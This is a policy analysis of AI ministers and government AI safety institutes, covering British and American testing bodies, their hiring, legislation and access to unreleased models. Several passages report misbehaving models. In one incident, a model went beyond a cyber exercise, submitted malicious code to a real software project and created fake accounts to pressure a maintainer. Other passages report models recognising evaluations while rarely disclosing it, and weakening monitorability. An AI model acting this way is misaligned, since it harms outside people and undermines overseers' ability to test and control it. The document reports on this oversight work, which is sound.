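Narayan's record on frontier models since July 2026 consists mostly of funding and plans. In September he told Parliament of £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents. The money came through the Defence Investment Plan, so the government might well have spent it without an AI minister. In October he announced that two pilot projects had used frontier models to help find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems, which probably reduced risk.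 The government said it would explore, consider or look at most of the other measures in the Cabinet Office's announcement, including the reporting of near misses.

In June 2026 Solomon confirmed that Canada had joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public, to search their own systems for security flaws. Canada gained a useful defensive tool, but the scheme does not give the government a way to test whether Mythos itself is safe. Having an AI minister was probably not why Canada was admitted, since Anthropic was adding 150 organisations in more than 15 countries at the time (Global News, 2026).

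### The laws that did not arrive

A minister without powers can ask the legislature to create some. On frontier models, neither Britain nor Canada has done so.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Stanciuc noted that the bill to introduce them was already long delayed when Narayan took a seat at the Cabinet table. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. That month Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

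His senior colleagues have since made a law less likely. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted international agreement on common principles before any dedicated AI law, and the government has no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to get that agreement at the November 2027 summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

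Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December. He rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He argued that companies might respond by keeping their best models out of Britain, as Constantin reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country. Reynolds runs one of the two departments that Narayan works in, so Narayan would have to persuade him before introducing a law.

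In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that laws are not enough without expert institutions. He is right, but AISI has experts and, unlike the factory inspectors, no law to enforce.

Canada's first attempt at an AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, predates its AI minister, Evan Solomon. It was part of a larger bill that died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*. On 15 June 2026, Solomon introduced Bill C-36 to replace the larger bill's privacy provisions. The new bill regulates automated decisions and sets penalties of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, but it contains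 no standalone AI statute, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) shows that MPs had not begun second-reading debate by July. Solomon expects the bill's rules on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price, to take effect no earlier than 2028, according to paNOW's *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026).

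If the bill passes, a new commission would enforce it, rather than Solomon. JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026) describes Geist's objections that the commission could hold secret hearings and make decisions with only one member, whom the federal cabinet would appoint. The commission could therefore have strong powers over companies while being poorly protected from ministers' influence.

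Solomon has defended going slowly. After the shooting, he said that the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate, and that "Hard cases make bad laws", Narcity reported. His caution has some merit, because a law written in the weeks after a massacre might have required reports on thousands of harmless users. But a government that waits for a company's information before regulating lets the company influence the timetable, and a legal right to the information would have removed the need to wait.

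Kazakhstan's president, Tokayev, signed an AI act in November 2025, two months after he created the AI ministry. The act bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires labels on AI-generated content. Legislators had started work on it before the ministry existed, so the ministry deserves little credit for it.

### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT both promotes and regulates AI under the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The ministry draws up a national AI plan every three years and supports research, training data and data centres. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce the risks of those models. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct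 a violation.

The act also lets the science minister run an AI safety institute, which the government had opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute. In October 2025 the government made the science minister a deputy prime minister. The minister now has high rank, a technical institute and legal powers, and none of the ministers in Britain, Canada, France or the UAE has all three. If the institute finds a dangerous flaw, the ministry does not have to persuade another department to act.

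The penalties in South Korea's act are weak. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a large developer would hardly notice. The ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect. South Korea has a stronger design than the other countries with AI ministers, but there will be no fines to judge it by before 2027. Any body that has to both build up an industry and regulate it may find it hard to be strict.

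### Why governments grant the rank

A seat in cabinet may put risk on the government's agenda, or governments may create the seat to promote the industry. Narayan has given both explanations for the same appointment. In the Cabinet Office's July 2026 announcement of the AI Taskforce, he said that AI was at the Cabinet table "so we can reindustrialise with AI, secure our country, and support our public services". In October he said that the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe, and that this was why he had the seat. His rank had not changed by then, but the government had spent the summer dealing with escaped AI agents.

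Solomon's emphasis has moved in the same direction. In May 2025 Adegboyega Ojo, who researches AI governance at Carleton University, took the creation of Solomon's post as a sign that the government would prioritise AI development, according to Global Finance. By November 2026, after the shooting and a year of rapid progress in AI, Solomon was telling reporters, "Our number one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

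The better evidence that rank helps is the Cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced in November, with himself as chair. This changes the agenda, because ministers will now have to discuss AI regularly. But Burnham also created Narayan's post, and he raised his safety proposals with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind himself. The committee may result more from the prime minister's interest in AI than from anything his AI minister did. Soon after the reshuffle, Dods Political Intelligence asked in *Kanishka Narayan* whether the promotion would affect decisions or only give AI more prominence, and Burnham and Reynolds have made the decisions about legislation since then.

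The wish to promote the industry better explains why governments created these posts. The mandates are mostly about growth, and business welcomed the British appointment for that reason. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, said that it showed the government understood AI's importance "to our future economy", according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The order of events also fits, since neither Britain nor Canada had an AI minister in cabinet when it set up its safety institute. Britain founded its institute in 2023, when its AI minister held only a junior post. Canada created its institute in November 2024, six months before it appointed Solomon, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025).

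The United States has no AI minister, yet the White House got six companies to agree to outside safety audits. No AI minister has obtained a commitment from so many developers at once, most likely because all six companies are American and the president made the request.

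## Building technical expertise inside government

Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to check what OpenAI had told him, and Narayan relies on AISI in much the same way. An institute can do this job only if it employs people who can find flaws that a model's developer missed. Most of those people work for the developers, which usually pay more than governments and can have an applicant at work in about a week.

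### Hiring, pay and computing power

A government's own hiring rules are the first obstacle. The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, can grant exceptions. In 2024 the technology department, which then housed AISI, argued that the institute had an urgent goal and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a new kind of permission called a Class Approval. AISI could fill a small number of posts of a specified type without the usual competition, provided that it put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on its hiring. The Commission raised the department's allowance after watching how AISI used the first approvals.

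Some of these jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom AISI appointed in April 2025 for 24 months. AISI will have to extend that appointment or find a successor by spring 2027, unless it has already made the post permanent. Short contracts may suit researchers who don't want a civil service career, but an institute that depends on such contracts has to keep replacing the expertise it loses when staff leave.

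Low pay is harder to fix than slow hiring. AISI still pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In the United States, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that a technical employee on that salary costs about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's budget of roughly $15 million would cover about 43 people and nothing else. The agency that houses CAISI can pay senior researchers above the scale, by using special scientific posts or hiring outside the normal civil service system, but it needs the money to do so.

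An institute can also borrow staff. Other federal agencies can lend them to CAISI without charge, although IFP considers such loans too piecemeal to support even a minimal version of the centre. Borrowing from industry brings in more relevant skills but carries a greater risk of capture. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes mixed evidence on that risk. Commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office. But some studies found that companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would reward officials for being competent and strict. Von Knebel also argues that underfunded regulators depend more on companies for information and staff, so a government that spends less on expertise may end up with a less independent regulator.

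Testers also need computing power, because what a model can do depends partly on how long it works on a problem. A tester who stops a model after one hour might conclude that it cannot break into a network, when it would have succeeded after fifteen hours. AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests could understate the cyber risks of new models, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has priority access to public supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rapidly rising computing costs were putting financial pressure on many other evaluators, and that some were getting far less time with each model.

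Researchers who take a pay cut to join a government institute probably do so partly because it offers work that is hard to find elsewhere. Tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge that governments hold and companies mostly lack. Government testers also see unreleased models from several competing developers, while a safety researcher at one company mostly sees that company's own.

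### From task force to institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 and described as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the technology department (DSIT), gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research, and share information with governments, companies and the public. The paper said it was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions.

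AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and describes itself as "like a startup in the government". Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Between them, its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also supports outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants.

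AISI's most widely shared product is Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A tester supplies a set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect runs a chosen model through them and records what it did. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations. Sharing software also helps AISI itself, because many of its staff are on short contracts and a method written into shared software remains after its inventor leaves. Shared software also lets a small institute start testing without hiring engineers to build the tools.

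### What AISI's tests found

AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. By then, DIGIT reported, models could succeed more than 40% of the time at software tasks that take a person an hour, up from below 5% two years earlier. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* also reported that in 2025 a model for the first time completed a cyber task that would require up to ten years of experience.

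AISI's testers have also found flaws in the models they examined. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that they had identified "a large number", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report, put the number at dozens. The department had a reason to make the institute look good, but developers also credit AISI with findings in their own documents. These counts do not measure how many flaws AISI missed.

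The most striking results came on 1 December 2026 from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many good security practices and, unlike earlier ranges, has no weaknesses that AISI planted.

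Two OpenAI models broke in anyway, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
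| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its cyber ranges before. The results measure the models' capabilities, and an ordinary customer might not get the same help, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network also had no defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

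The test's twelve runs cost about $168 each, or roughly $2,000 in total, far less than the cost of five months of specialists' work. AISI had to have the range ready in advance because it had GPT-6.2 Astra for testing only from 10 to 13 November. A government that waited for an alarming model before hiring testers would have had no time to build anything comparable.

Zero Energy was also out of date as a measure of the best models the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". It can still show whether later models get in faster, or when cheaper models catch up, but it cannot rank models that all succeed. This is a problem for IFP's plan for CAISI, which assumes that most tests can run for many years without major updates, so the centre could hire most of its engineers early and later move them to other work.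 If hard tests last only months, an institute has to keep the engineers who build them, and IFP's cost estimate is probably too low.

A day later AISI published less dramatic findings that may matter more. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop it before it does damage. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

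Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when AISI measured this ability earlier in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on the model to mention its suspicions would have missed nearly all of them. Detecting them takes researchers who can design a test for evaluation awareness, and a body that bought standard evaluations from a contractor might never have thought to ask for one.

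### An accident during testing

AISI's expertise did not prevent a serious accident in July 2026. Its staff had set Anthropic's Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had left internet access on, as was then normal in AISI's cyber tests, to give the model the tools a real attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that the model had caused no real-world harm.

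AISI published an incident report on 4 August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The accident supports two of the arguments about central bodies. Drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities takes different skills from containing it, and AISI needed help with containment from the NCSC, an older agency with a different job. When a country has put most of its testers in one institute, a single mistake can also halt much of its riskiest testing for weeks, as happened here while new models were arriving quickly. But AISI had enough engineers to rebuild its defences in about two months while other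 work continued. A team of five in a sectoral regulator would have struggled to do that, and might not have noticed the incident.

### CAISI's smaller operation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. Its 2026 budget of about $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that it is spreading over two years, from a government technology fund. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, but this count is not comparable with AISI's 30 systems because testers can evaluate one system several times.

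CAISI is small but well regarded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reported that many people think CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. CAISI's example suggests that a government can attract a few excellent people on a modest budget.

The US government may find it harder to keep attracting technical experts. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job would reasonably worry about both events, since most qualified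 candidates have worked for one of a handful of companies and many researchers want their work to be read. Exemptions from government pay rules would not address these concerns.

IFP estimated how much annual funding CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it. A limited version, able to run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, would cost $26 million. A fully equipped one would cost $84 million. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, close to the cost of the limited version, but the administration prepared it before the release of Mythos Preview. A House bill would provide $20 million, because a procedural rule stopped its supporters from asking for more.

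The larger of IFP's estimates is close to what Britain already spends. IFP also calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. That figure is useful for pressing Congress to spend more, but it is a poor guide to need, because a larger country does not have to spend more to test the same model.

### Comparing the two institutes

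Transformer compared the two bodies and found that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also looked at the documents that developers publish about their models' abilities and risks. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, but none from CAISI.

This is weak evidence that Britain has found the better institutional form, because the companies wrote the documents and chose whom to credit. CAISI may have found flaws that it reported privately or that the government classified, and after June it could not publish its own account. Its testers can find serious flaws, as they did in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

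The number of flaws is also small, so CAISI's absence could be due to chance. CAISI has roughly a quarter of the two institutes' combined staff. If each flaw credited in the two documents had a one in four chance of being CAISI's, and there were six flaws in total, the chance that none would be CAISI's is 0.75^6, or about 18%. The count of six is invented, but Transformer described the flaws as "multiple", so it may not be far off. Flaws also tend to come in batches, because a tester who finds one way past a safeguard often finds several variants. This makes it more likely that no flaws would be credited to CAISI.

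Even a real difference in performance between AISI and CAISI would be weak evidence about the effect of institutional form, because their forms are nearly the same. Both are technical units inside a larger part of government. Neither can compel a company to do anything or has statutory protection. The obvious differences between them are money, staff and political support. AISI has six times the money and three times the staff, which gives it nearly twice as much per person to spend on computing, grants or pay.

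AISI answered to a cabinet minister's department until July, when it moved to the centre of government, whereas CAISI is part of a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Transformer found that AISI had more influence across government, and its closeness to ministers may have helped it win funding in the first place. But AISI had its funding and reputation before the move to the centre, so the move cannot explain them.

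### The smaller institutes

Governments in ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Most built on an organisation they already had. Japan put its institute inside a state agency for information technology, and South Korea put its own inside a state research institute. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University. India chose a hub that distributes work to universities and other partners. France's institute coordinates several existing public laboratories and agencies, and is not a separate legal body.

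Canada's 2024 budget promised the country's institute the equivalent of about 10 million Canadian dollars a year, less than a tenth of what AISI gets. With that much money, an institute can fund good research and examine particular questions, such as OpenAI's detection systems, but could not maintain a series of cyber ranges that each take months to build.

Institutes can respond by sharing the work. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of institutes, whose members have since tested some of the same models together, including in languages other than English. Joint tests help members find out whether a result depends on the model or on how one team set up the test. A small institute can also contribute what AISI lacks, such as testers who can judge whether a model's safeguards work in Japanese or Korean. AISI has also made separate agreements,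 and in 2026 it announced closer cooperation with Germany and with Australia's institute.

The network is limited by what its members can share. A developer that trusts AISI with an unreleased model has not agreed to share it with nine other governments. Governments are also least willing to pass on the most sensitive results, those on weapons or attacks against infrastructure. Joint testing therefore works best for models that are already public, when the results come too late to affect the release.

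### A separate body, or money and freedom to hire?

AISI's record is the best evidence that concentrating AI work in one body builds expertise. It is unclear how much of its success came from being a distinct institute and how much came from resources that a government could have given to any regulator or department.

AISI's freedom to hire quickly did not depend on its being a distinct institute. The Civil Service Commission gave the enlarged allowance to the technology department, an ordinary ministry. The Commission explains that its ten categories of exception are available to departments generally, and it has since extended Class Approvals to other organisations. A medicines regulator that wanted three machine-learning researchers could make much the same case that AISI made in 2024.

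NIST also has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP says that roughly 70% of it is flexible, so the agency's leaders could in principle enlarge CAISI considerably without a new institution or appropriation. But they would have to take the money from NIST's other laboratories. A separate body with its own budget would not have to compete for money every year with older programmes in the same agency. This advantage is limited, because a legislature can underfund a separate body too.

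Gathering the testers in one place matters more. If a government spread AISI's 100 specialists evenly over ten regulators, each team of ten would need its own test networks and its own arrangements with developers. Zero Energy took five months to build, regardless of how many people later used it. One shared team would do this kind of lengthy setup once instead of ten times. Experts in biological weapons also need to work alongside people who know how to get the most out of a model, which is easier in a shared team.

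A shared team does not have to be an independent organisation. AISI has always been part of a larger department or office, and its testing continued after the government moved it in July. One team also cannot hold all the knowledge it needs. AISI drew on the NCSC for Zero Energy and again after its accident, and IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the departments that already study those weapons.

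Other parts of government can also do skilled work with frontier models. The Government Cyber Unit, not AISI, worked on the British pilot projects that repaired government software, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Using a model to repair software is easier than finding out what it might do if misused, but both tasks need some of the same people.

Money and hiring freedom therefore probably explain most of AISI's success, and pooling its specialists explains much of the rest. The institute's appeal to researchers may be the hardest part to copy, because they join partly for the mission and partly to work with the good researchers already there. Recruitment at the organisations that have since received Class Approvals could test this. If they can hire comparable specialists at similar pay, a distinct AI institute is less necessary than it seems, but if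 they can't, AISI's name and existing researchers mattered more than its hiring rules.

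## Getting access to unreleased models

An institute without legal powers can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. AISI and CAISI both rely on voluntary agreements with companies, and in the autumn of 2026 a White House request to two companies interrupted AISI's access.

### How voluntary access works

An institute usually signs a separate memorandum of understanding with each developer. The memorandum sets out what both sides intend to do and seldom creates duties that a court would enforce. Some memoranda cover research as well as testing. For example, the AI Security Institute has announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

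Testers seldom need a copy of the model, because they can send it tasks through the developer's servers. But they need more access than ordinary customers get. A model's safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests, so testing with them on shows how well they work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. In July, AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. Testers may also ask for internal documents, because knowing how a safeguard works helps them attack it more thoroughly.

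Evaluators often have little time with an unreleased model. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for at most 96 hours in November. At the median run time on Zero Energy, that was enough for about six consecutive runs. AISI completed twelve, so it must have run several at once. Running tests in parallel saves time, but it doesn't help researchers who need to study one result before they design the next test. Under the American order of June 2026, access could last up to 30 days.

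AISI publishes its own reports, but CAISI has been unable to do so since June, and the public now learns of its findings on a new model mainly when the developer chooses to describe them.

Either side can withdraw without going to court. A developer can withhold its next model, and an institute can decline to test, as AISI did when it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July accident.

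### The American agreements

CAISI, then under its old name, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements cover testing models before and after release, and related research. The department had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI and Trump's AI Action Plan.

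The renegotiation is mixed evidence about whether the agreements will last. They survived a change of president, even though observers had expected the new administration to shift the institute's focus from safety to speeding up AI. But the administration could rewrite the terms without asking Congress, and so could a later one.

The companies may have felt some pressure to sign. A day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering pre-clearance, under which a company would need permission to release a model. Those reports cannot have caused the agreements, which must have taken longer than a day to negotiate. But if the companies already expected compulsory checks, they had a good reason to volunteer for milder ones.

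### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, as Jones (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. It was the first time that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

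The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

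The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern, because a model that is good at finding security flaws could find some in American government networks, and officials would want to repair those first. But a senior official also gave Politico a much broader reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, unless American agencies had always finished before AISI began.

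Compliance with the September request was voluntary, but a developer that refused might have received an order instead. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), a US export order in June cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, from Mythos, while Cisco and some other early users kept their preview access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign institute's voluntary access therefore depends on the developer's government as well as on the developer.

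Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged that it had not had access to Mythos 5.1, the only model it certainly missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed this.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. It was longer for Anthropic, which had released Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, at least 32 days before the reversal.

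AISI lost the chance to find flaws in Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic could still fix them before release. If Kelly's account is right, it lost the same chance with the other three models. It could have tried those as a customer after their launch, but the safeguards would have kept it from properly measuring what they could do. Nobody can say how many flaws it would have found. CAISI could not publish its own assessments, so neither institute could give the public an independent view of these models before their release.

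By 10 November AISI had regained access, and OpenAI was letting it test GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) recounts that the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. If that is right, it is some of the best evidence that an AI minister can help safety, because AISI's pre-release testing depends on this access. But the prime minister, Burnham, may have had more to do with it, since he had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. The Trump administration also seemed to be softening for its own reasons. Two days before the reversal became public, its AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents with their models.

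### Does dependence make testers timid?

An institute that can lose its access has a reason to be useful and discreet, and discretion can turn into a reluctance to criticise, even if its staff care only about safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute's private reports lead a developer to fix five serious flaws a year, and that a harsh public report would have a 20% chance of ending its access for three years. Publishing would then leave an expected 0.2 × 15 = 3 flaws unfixed. The institute should publish only if the publicity would do more good than fixing three flaws, and for many criticisms it would not.

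Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. This adds to the pressure, because a developer that disliked AISI's reports could go to one of them instead and still say that outsiders had tested its model.

AISI has shown few signs of timidity, however. Its August report on the Mythos 5 accident reflected badly on a model from Anthropic, a leading developer. But AISI also admitted its own mistake in the report, so it might have had to publish it whatever Anthropic thought.

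AISI's conduct in October is better evidence that it is not timid, because it made a disagreement with Anthropic public. The two published separate investigations of the incident on 23 October, only 12 days after the news that AISI's access was back. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models were more aware of being tested. A developer would much prefer the first explanation, since the second means that the good behaviour might not last outside the test.

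The most widely reported warning came on 30 November, when AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

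The letter is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that Burnham asked AISI to publish it, so its publication doesn't show what the institute would have done on its own. The letter also warned about the whole industry, which is less likely to offend the developer whose model an institute wants access to next than criticising that developer alone. Reports on capabilities have a similar weakness, because a company may not mind a government saying its model is powerful.

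The effect is more likely to appear in what AISI says about regulation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Its staff know better than almost anyone whether voluntary access is enough. If they said publicly that it wasn't, they would be asking for power over companies whose goodwill they need, and contradicting ministers who have put off a law. In a statement, the prime minister politely asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models.

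Outsiders would struggle to detect any softening, since it would consist of milder wording, missing findings and tests not run. They could look for it by comparing AISI's reports on models it tested with the developer's consent with its reports on open models, which anyone can download. If depending on that consent softens AISI's reports, those on open models should be harsher.

The American request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 much better than punishment for the August report does, even though the decision came about five weeks after that report. The request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic later published its own investigation alongside AISI's. Discretion would therefore not have protected AISI in September, because it lost access for reasons unrelated to anything it had said. AISI has mostly resisted the pressure to be quiet, probably in part because developers value its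 expertise. A smaller institute with less to offer might find that harder.

### A right of access

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. The EU already has a legal right to demand access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to end AISI's reliance on goodwill.

A law of this kind would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations. It might have helped with the three models launched on 22 September, provided the companies sold them in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic could then have told the White House that British law required them to share the models, which would have been a stronger answer than an appeal to goodwill. But if the White House had responded with a binding export order, the companies would have had to break one country's law or keep the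 models out of Britain.

An agreement between the two governments would deal with that problem more directly. Britain could accept that American agencies go first, in return for a guaranteed number of days with each model before its release. A president could break that promise, but the breach would at least be public. Burnham's proposal that the G20 agree to let independent experts check how developers manage risks could extend the principle to more countries. The leaders' summit that might approve it is not until November 2027.

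Without a new law, the British government could also refuse to buy a model for public services unless AISI had tested it first, with the safeguards off where necessary. This would work only on developers that wanted the contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a related approach for critical infrastructure, in which AISI would help set the requirements for British firms that check the models.

Companies can object that compulsory testing would expose their secrets. The law could limit this risk by letting developers withhold a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that a thief would need to copy it. Testers don't need the weights if they use the model through the developer's servers, and the law could punish any official who leaked what they learned.

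AISI's accident in July strengthened the security objection by showing that testing a model without safeguards can put outsiders at risk. Every additional organisation with this kind of access is also another target for spies. But keeping the testers out would not make the models safe from theft. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security could not stop a hostile state from taking their models. A law could set security standards for both developers and testers.

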